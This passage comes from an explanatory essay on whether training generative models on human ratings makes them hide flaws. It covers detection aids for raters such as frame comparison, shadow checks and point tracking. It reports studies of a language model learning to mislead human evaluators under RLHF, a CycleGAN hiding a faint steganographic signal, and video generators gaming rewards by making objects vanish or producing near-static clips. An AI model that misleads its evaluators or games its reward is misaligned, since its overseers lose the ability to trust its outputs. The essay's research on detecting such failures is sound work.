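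These results are consistent with concealment. Another experiment strengthens that interpretation because it resembles the comparison missing for video. In it, the researchers trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it cut the stories off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not check it, so persuasion was the main way to earn a higher score. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

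The critics then repeated the training that used votes between chatbots. With the original setup, they also found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

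Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the original evaluators may still have been misled. But their work makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally give the models enough information to answer.

The disputed setup may still resemble a simulated world in which neither the model nor the rater retains the mug's colour. The critics' results suggest that concealment is most likely when training cannot reward the correct answer, and least likely when giving the correct answer is an easy way to score well.

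### Blue jays and evolving moths

In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) had blue jays hunt for digital moths on computer screens. Many artificial genes together determined the brightness of each pixel in a moth's wings. Moths that the jays overlooked contributed more to the next generation, and the researchers compared the hunted population with others that evolved without the jays.

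*Revisiting Bond and Kamil 2002* (Sridhar, 2020) reports that the hunted moths became both harder to see and more varied. They became more varied because predators attack common patterns disproportionately often, which gives a rare pattern an advantage until it becomes common. In an earlier experiment, Bond and Kamil had jays hunt three fixed patterns. The best-hidden pattern became the most common, but the other two survived.

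People can play the predator too. In *Interactive Evolution of Camouflage*, Reynolds (2011) showed a player ten computer-made textures on top of a photograph. The player clicked on the five that stood out most, and the program replaced those five with randomly mutated offspring of the others. After about 2,000 rounds, a population of camouflaged textures had evolved. The textures became harder to see because the player kept removing the most visible ones, which didn't require knowing what good camouflage looked like.

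In *Interactive Evolution of Camouflage*, the player had to remove five textures every round, even if all of them were well hidden. A preference test that doesn't allow ties also forces a choice, so selection can act on a faint difference if it repeatedly affects which option people pick.

In both experiments, a moth can survive the jay only by being hard to see. A generator's flaw can either be hidden from the observer or fixed. The experiments therefore show that repeated selection by an observer can produce things that the observer misses, but they can't show how often optimising a generator would hide a flaw that could have been fixed.

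The variety of the moths suggests that training also risks replacing a few common errors with many rare ones. This could happen if raters become good at spotting the errors they see most often, as the jays did with common moths. None of the generator studies described here tests this. The effect would depend on raters continuing to judge new clips, because a frozen reward model would not adapt as they do.

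### A hidden signal with no one watching

Information can also end up hidden in an image when no person judges the images during training. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler examined a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then turn the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded it for recovering the original photograph and for producing maps that another network accepted as real. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the system learned to store the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, then used the pattern to restore them.

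No rater had taught the system what people overlook, although the result resembles concealment. One part of the training rewarded the system for keeping the details and another penalised it for visible marks, and a faint pattern met both requirements. The case shows that optimisation can produce signals too faint for people to see, but it is not evidence that human ratings lead a video generator to do so.

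### The comparison that is still missing

The missing experiment would train one copy of a generator on ordinary ratings and another on checks by a reliable instrument, then count the flaws in each one's output that people fail to notice. *PhyMotion* has two copies, but the first learned from a reward model, so it would be hard to tell whether any increase in unnoticed flaws came from the raters or from the reward model's own mistakes. Training that copy directly on people's choices, as in *DenseDPO*, would rule out the reward model as a cause.

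The count would also need an instrument that neither copy had trained on. Otherwise the second copy could score well by exploiting the instrument, as the generator did when it made falling objects disappear. Finally, new raters would have to watch clips from both copies and from the original generator. Only their answers could show which of the measured flaws are hidden, and whether training on ratings had made those flaws more common.

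## What helps people catch what they would otherwise miss?

To find out whether training favours hidden flaws, researchers need a way to detect flaws that people miss in ordinary viewing. Several aids can help, but each deals with a particular kind of miss. Slow motion doesn't help a rater who is watching the wrong part of the picture, and a checklist doesn't help someone who can't work out where a shadow should fall.

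| Why the rater missed the flaw | What can help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The rater was looking elsewhere | Replay with a named object to watch | Somebody has to choose the object |
| Something masked the moment of change | Switching between frames from before and after | A moving camera changes the whole picture |
| The change was too gradual | Comparing the first and last frames, or speeding up the clip | Some slow changes are legitimate |
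| The detail was too small or too brief | Magnification, slow motion | The rater has to know where to look |
| The rater noticed something but didn't report it | A forced choice, or encouragement to report doubts | Encouragement adds false alarms |
| The rater couldn't work out what should have happened | Reference footage, geometric checks | Many scenes have no reference |

### Replay, frame comparison and magnification

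In change blindness experiments, people found changes far more easily when one picture replaced the other instantly, with no blank or slow dissolve in between. This suggests a simple way to catch changes that happen while something is hidden. If a mug changes from blue to green while a sleeve covers it, a rater can take one frame from before and one from after, then switch back and forth between them. The mug will flash blue and green, which will draw the eye. This works best on fairly still scenes, because if the camera or a crowd has moved, other parts of the picture will flash too.

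The same trick also works in simulated worlds. A visitor can save a picture of the café before turning to the window, return to exactly the same camera position, and switch between the two views. They then don't have to remember the mug's colour, but they still have to judge whether the scene should have changed in the meantime.

Slow motion gives a rater more time to see a brief glitch, but it makes a gradual change even slower. If a jacket drifts from red to orange, the change should be easier to notice when the video is sped up. The expert annotators of *Physion-Eval* could use slow motion, but they also had training and a reviewer, so their results don't show how much slow motion helped.

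Magnifying an image can reveal flaws that people would otherwise miss. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) inspected 500 generated faces and found that skin made by the generator StyleGAN3 often contains tiny oval or diamond-shaped textures that are hard to see at normal size but obvious when enlarged.

Their experiment also tested side-by-side viewing. Participants judged some faces alone, and in other trials picked the real face from a pair. They did better with pairs for four of the five generators. However, choosing from a pair is easier even for someone who sees nothing extra in it. For an observer with no leaning towards either answer, signal detection theory predicts

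z(share correct with pairs) = √2 × z(share correct with single faces)

When the fakes came from a generator called GRAM-HD, one group judged 70% of single faces correctly. That accuracy predicts a score of 77% on pairs, and the group scored 78%. For faces from GPT-5, they scored 82% on single faces, which predicts 90% on pairs, and they scored 89%. So seeing faces in pairs probably didn't help people notice more. The two faces belonged to different people, which left little to compare. A reference video of the same scene, like the one raters watched in *PhysInOne*, gives people much more to compare because it shows, for example, where a ball should have landed.

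### Sharper questions and clips without flaws

Telling people what to look for helps them far more than a general warning does, as the studies with brain scans and actor films showed. Evaluators also need to ask separate questions about problems that a good-looking clip can hide.

Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, generated 119 clips of robots from prompts that stated a property not visible in the first frame. One prompt described the tea in an ordinary teapot as thick, like molasses. People rated 47 of the clips as mostly or fully plausible, but in 34 of those the objects didn't behave as the prompt required. The tea poured like water, as tea normally does, so a rater who sees only the clip can't catch the flaw.

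One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34 clips, and its robots often hardly moved. People gave one nearly static clip the top score for plausibility. Half of the plausible clips from other generators also ignored the stated property. In a clip with the opposite error, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed put, but the robot's hand passed through it. A single question about realism would not separate these cases, so the researchers asked separately about visible physics, the stated property and whether the robot finished its task.

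Specific questions can also make people report more flaws than there are, and an evaluator can measure this only by including flawless clips. If raters wrongly flag about 10% of these clips, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 independent judgements of them.

*PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested how well a machine critic found impossible events in video clips when given different hints about their origin. In the first condition the critic was told nothing about where the clips came from, in the second that a clip might be generated, and in the third that it definitely was. With each stronger hint, the critic caught more impossible events but also wrongly rejected more possible ones. It seemed to treat "generated" as a reason to expect bad physics.

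If every flawed clip is generated and every unflawed clip is real footage, a critic or a person can score well by recognising the look of generated video. Wang and colleagues therefore built a test with 250 flawed clips and 250 unflawed ones, some of which were also generated. The *Physion-Eval* test of ordinary viewers compared glitched clips with real footage, so some of its viewers' success may have come from recognising generated video rather than noticing bad physics.

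Generated clips are hard to certify as flawless, because the person choosing them may miss a flaw. Passing real footage through a generator's own encoder and decoder might avoid this problem, since it should give the footage some of the texture of generated video without changing what happens in it.

### Training people to spot generated faces

In June 2026, news reports said that a short course could nearly double people's ability to spot generated faces. The research behind them is by Dawel, George and colleagues, in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. As the researchers explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, 45 people rated around 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They were told which faces were generated but had to work out for themselves how the six qualities differed. (Generated faces tend to be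 more symmetrical and attractive, and less expressive and memorable.)

In one test, participants picked the generated face from a set of three. After training, their average accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on new faces. Guessing would give 33%, so the raw scores understate the gain. With the earlier correction for guessing, the share who knew the answer rose from about 10% to 70%. Every participant improved, and a control study ruled out practice as the explanation. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results.

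All the generated faces came from StyleGAN3, and Dawel and colleagues don't yet know whether the skill lasts or carries over to other generators. They argue that overall impressions may stay useful for longer than particular glitches, which can disappear with a software update (Macdonald, 2026, *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*). That is a reasonable hope, but the researchers also warn that the clues may shift.

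The course has a more basic limitation for raters of generated video. Unusual facial symmetry isn't a flaw. Learning to recognise it helps people judge whether a face is real, but that is of little use to raters who already know that every clip is generated.

Training people to look for rendering errors is closer to a rater's task, but earlier attempts had mixed results. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, describe a short course that raised accuracy by about ten percentage points and a study in which written advice made no significant difference. In their own experiments, untrained people with ordinary face recognition skills flagged only about 30% of generated faces. Five minutes of examples and feedback improved performance significantly, with similar gains for super-recognisers, who are exceptionally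 good at recognising faces. Training also helped when people chose between two faces, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

Guo and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, with 524 people. Some took a general course covering errors from all five generators in the study, and others took a shorter course on one generator. Each person was then tested on faces from a single generator, and those who took the shorter course were tested on the one they had studied. The table shows the percentage of single faces judged correctly.

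| Generator | General course, before | After | Specific course, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 58.0 | 68.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 79.2 |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8 | 77.3 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 93.9 |

The general course made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion faces, because they began to mistake more real photographs for generated ones. It also increased these false alarms for StyleGAN3 and GPT-5. The specific courses did not significantly increase false alarms for any generator.

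Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again. Accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of 20 comparisons, and the average changes ranged from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.4. The main test reused the same pictures, but scores on new pictures followed a similar pattern. These results are encouraging, though about a third of the original group had dropped out and each comparison involved only a few dozen people.

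The study didn't test anyone on a generator that their course had left out, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other generators. People in the general course who learned errors typical of one generator started to see them in real photographs, which suggests the skill may not carry over well. A rater may also remember a clue long after generators stop producing it.

Training can help people tell generated pictures from real photographs without making them more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk on errors in anatomy, style, the workings of objects, physics and cultural setting. The speaker also warned them against relying too much on any one clue. Their accuracy rose 9 points from 72% (confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4),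 mostly because they judged real photographs 14.2 points more accurately. All the analysts heard the talk halfway through the test, so practice on the first 40 pictures may account for part of the improvement. They weren't tested again later.

### Checking shadows with a computer

Training can't easily fix a miss that comes from being unable to do the geometry by eye. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, have a person match shadows to objects and leave the rest mostly to a computer. The check works like this:

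1. The analyst clicks on a point in a shadow and draws a wedge from it, wide enough to be sure of containing the part of the object that cast that point.
2. A line from the shadow point through the right part of the object leads to the light source, so the light must lie somewhere in the wedge, which may extend far outside the picture.
3. Shading on a curved surface, such as a fold in a shirt, gives a weaker clue. The edge between its bright and dark sides only limits the light to one half of the picture plane.
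4. The computer turns each boundary into an inequality, n · (x − p) ≥ 0. Here x is the unknown position of the light, p is a point on the boundary and n is the direction pointing to the permitted side.
5. It then searches for a position that satisfies every inequality. Each one may be relaxed by an amount called slack, and the computer finds the position that needs the least slack in total.
6. It repeats the search with the directions reversed, in case the light is behind the camera.

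If either search needs no slack, one light could have cast all the shadows. If both need some, at least one shadow doesn't fit.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the sun has only a horizontal position. One lamppost's shadow puts it between 2 and 5, a second puts it between 3 and 5, and a third puts it between 9 and 12. The best compromise is 5, which satisfies the first two but needs a slack of 4 to reach the third range. This makes the third lamppost the most suspect. If there are only two shadows and they disagree, the check can't show which is wrong.

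Kee and colleagues checked whether the shadows in an image could all come from a single light. They found that those in a famous photograph of the 1969 moon landing could, but in a frame from an insurance advert, the shadow of a boy in mid-air didn't fit those of his parents and the house. This check still works after an image is compressed or shrunk, which often destroys the faint pixel patterns that automatic detectors rely on.

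The shadow check assumes one light source, so an image of a café with two lamps could fail even if nothing is wrong with it. Wide wedges prevent false alarms but let small errors through. Passing the check shows only that the shadows are consistent with each other. The check can't be used on a scene with no clear shadows.

### Tracking points and filming experiments

Other instruments measure movement. *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (Allen, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) uses software that tracks many points through a clip. A neural network trained on real footage then compresses some of these paths into a short summary and tries to reconstruct other paths from it. Natural movement should be easy to reconstruct because neighbouring points on a solid object move together. If fingers melt into one another, the reconstruction fails, which shows where and when the problem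 occurred.

The score is

TP / (TP + FP + FN)

averaged over several tolerances. TP counts predictions close to the tracked position. A prediction that is too far off counts twice, as a false positive (FP) and as a missed point (FN). If 80 of 100 visible points are close and 20 are too far away, the score is 80 / (80 + 20 + 20), or about 0.67.

Across clips from ten open-source generators, this score predicted people's ratings of realism and consistency at least as well as many alternatives. But agreement with people can't show that a method catches what people miss. Better evidence comes from a test in which Allen and colleagues deliberately distorted the movement in real clips. Their method was markedly more sensitive to these distortions than most competing methods.

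The method ignores appearance, so an unrealistic object can score well if it moves plausibly. The green mug would probably pass if it stayed where the blue one had been. A clip with no motion should also be very easy to reconstruct.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter test, Physics-IQ, which gives a generator the start of a filmed experiment and compares its continuation with what really happened. The researchers filmed each experiment twice because even real runs differ, and the difference between the two takes shows how closely a perfect generator could be expected to match the footage. The comparison can expose an error that looks natural, such as a ball rolling slightly too far. But it only works for scenes that someone has filmed, and most prompts have no single correct outcome.

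### Asking machine critics about specific errors

The critics tested in *Physion-Eval* did much worse than ordinary viewers. *PhysicsLENS* suggests that the question the critics were asked was part of the reason. It tested ten openly available models on 439 robot clips that people had rated, first asking whether a clip was physically plausible, then asking about particular errors, such as objects vanishing, floating, passing through each other or moving without contact.

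AUC measures how well a critic agrees with people. It is the chance that the critic ranks a clip people found plausible above one they found implausible, so guessing gives 0.5. The specific question raised agreement for eight of the ten critics. On clips without a hidden property, Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.55 to 0.75 and InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71. The specific question also told the critics to ignore how much movement there was and whether the robot succeeded, so the list of errors may not account for all of the improvement.

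Adding measurements of movement also raised the average critic's AUC for detecting any violation, from 0.58 to 0.72 with the original question. The measurements alone reached 0.70, and one of the most useful tracked whether objects vanished mid-clip. Critics remained poor at judging whether a robot clip respected a property stated in the prompt, and even Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.57 on this task.

The combined system's overall score of 0.72 for plausibility is less impressive than it seems, because on the clips with hidden properties, giving every clip its generator's average rating did about as well (0.72 against 0.71) without examining any clip. The system could still rank clips from the same generator to some extent, with an AUC of 0.67 on those clips.

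The wording of a question can greatly change a critic's verdict, so a developer could ask the same question in several ways and send the clip to a person if the answers conflict.

### People and machines judging together

A person and a machine can do better together than either alone if they miss different flaws. Suppose a rater flags 35% of flawed clips and 10% of sound ones, while a critic flags 40% and 10%. If their errors are independent and a flag from either counts, they catch 61% of flawed clips and wrongly flag 19% of sound ones. Youden's J, the first rate minus the second, rises to 0.42, from 0.25 for the rater and 0.30 for the critic. But if the critic catches everything the rater catches and only a little more, the pair catch just 40% of flawed clips while still wrongly flagging 19% of sound ones, and J falls to 0.21, worse than either alone. This could easily happen with a critic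 trained on human ratings.

In practice, people usually see a machine's prediction before they settle on their own judgment, and a wrong prediction can mislead them. Groh and colleagues tested this with manipulated videos in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022). Ordinary viewers and a leading detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Viewers who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

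It is probably safer to ask the rater for a verdict first, and then show them where to look rather than what the machine concluded. Point tracking can mark the moment when a hand deforms, and the shadow check can mark the shadow that doesn't fit. If the marker is wrong, the rater can see that nothing is there and loses only a few seconds. A marker may still draw their eyes away from an unmarked flaw, which is a reason to let them watch the whole clip without it first.

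### Keeping some checks out of training

If a developer trains a generator on any of these scores, the generator can learn to raise the score without removing the flaw. For example, a reward for correct falling led one generator to make objects disappear. The shadow check can't test a scene without shadows, the tracker ignores colour, and a nearly still clip can look plausible. A generator trained on all three could therefore score well by producing a motionless street under an overcast sky.

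Developers can guard against models exploiting the training reward by reserving some checks for evaluation. These checks need to work differently from the reward. A second model of human preferences is not enough, because one also gave high scores to Fu and colleagues' nearly frozen clips. A comparison with a filmed experiment, or a test that leaves a simulated room and returns to it, would have been harder to pass with so little motion.

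A reserved check also becomes less useful each time it influences a decision. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions of a generator and measures each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best-scoring version will look, on average, about 5.6 points better than it is, by luck. Testing the winner on fresh clips corrects for that luck. But if the winner scored well because the check can't detect its flaws, the check will miss them in the fresh clips too. Only a different instrument, or people using different aids, could find them.

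When a reserved check finds a problem, the developer's quickest fix is to add that check to the training reward. This may well be worth doing, but the check then no longer provides independent evidence, so the developer needs another to replace it.
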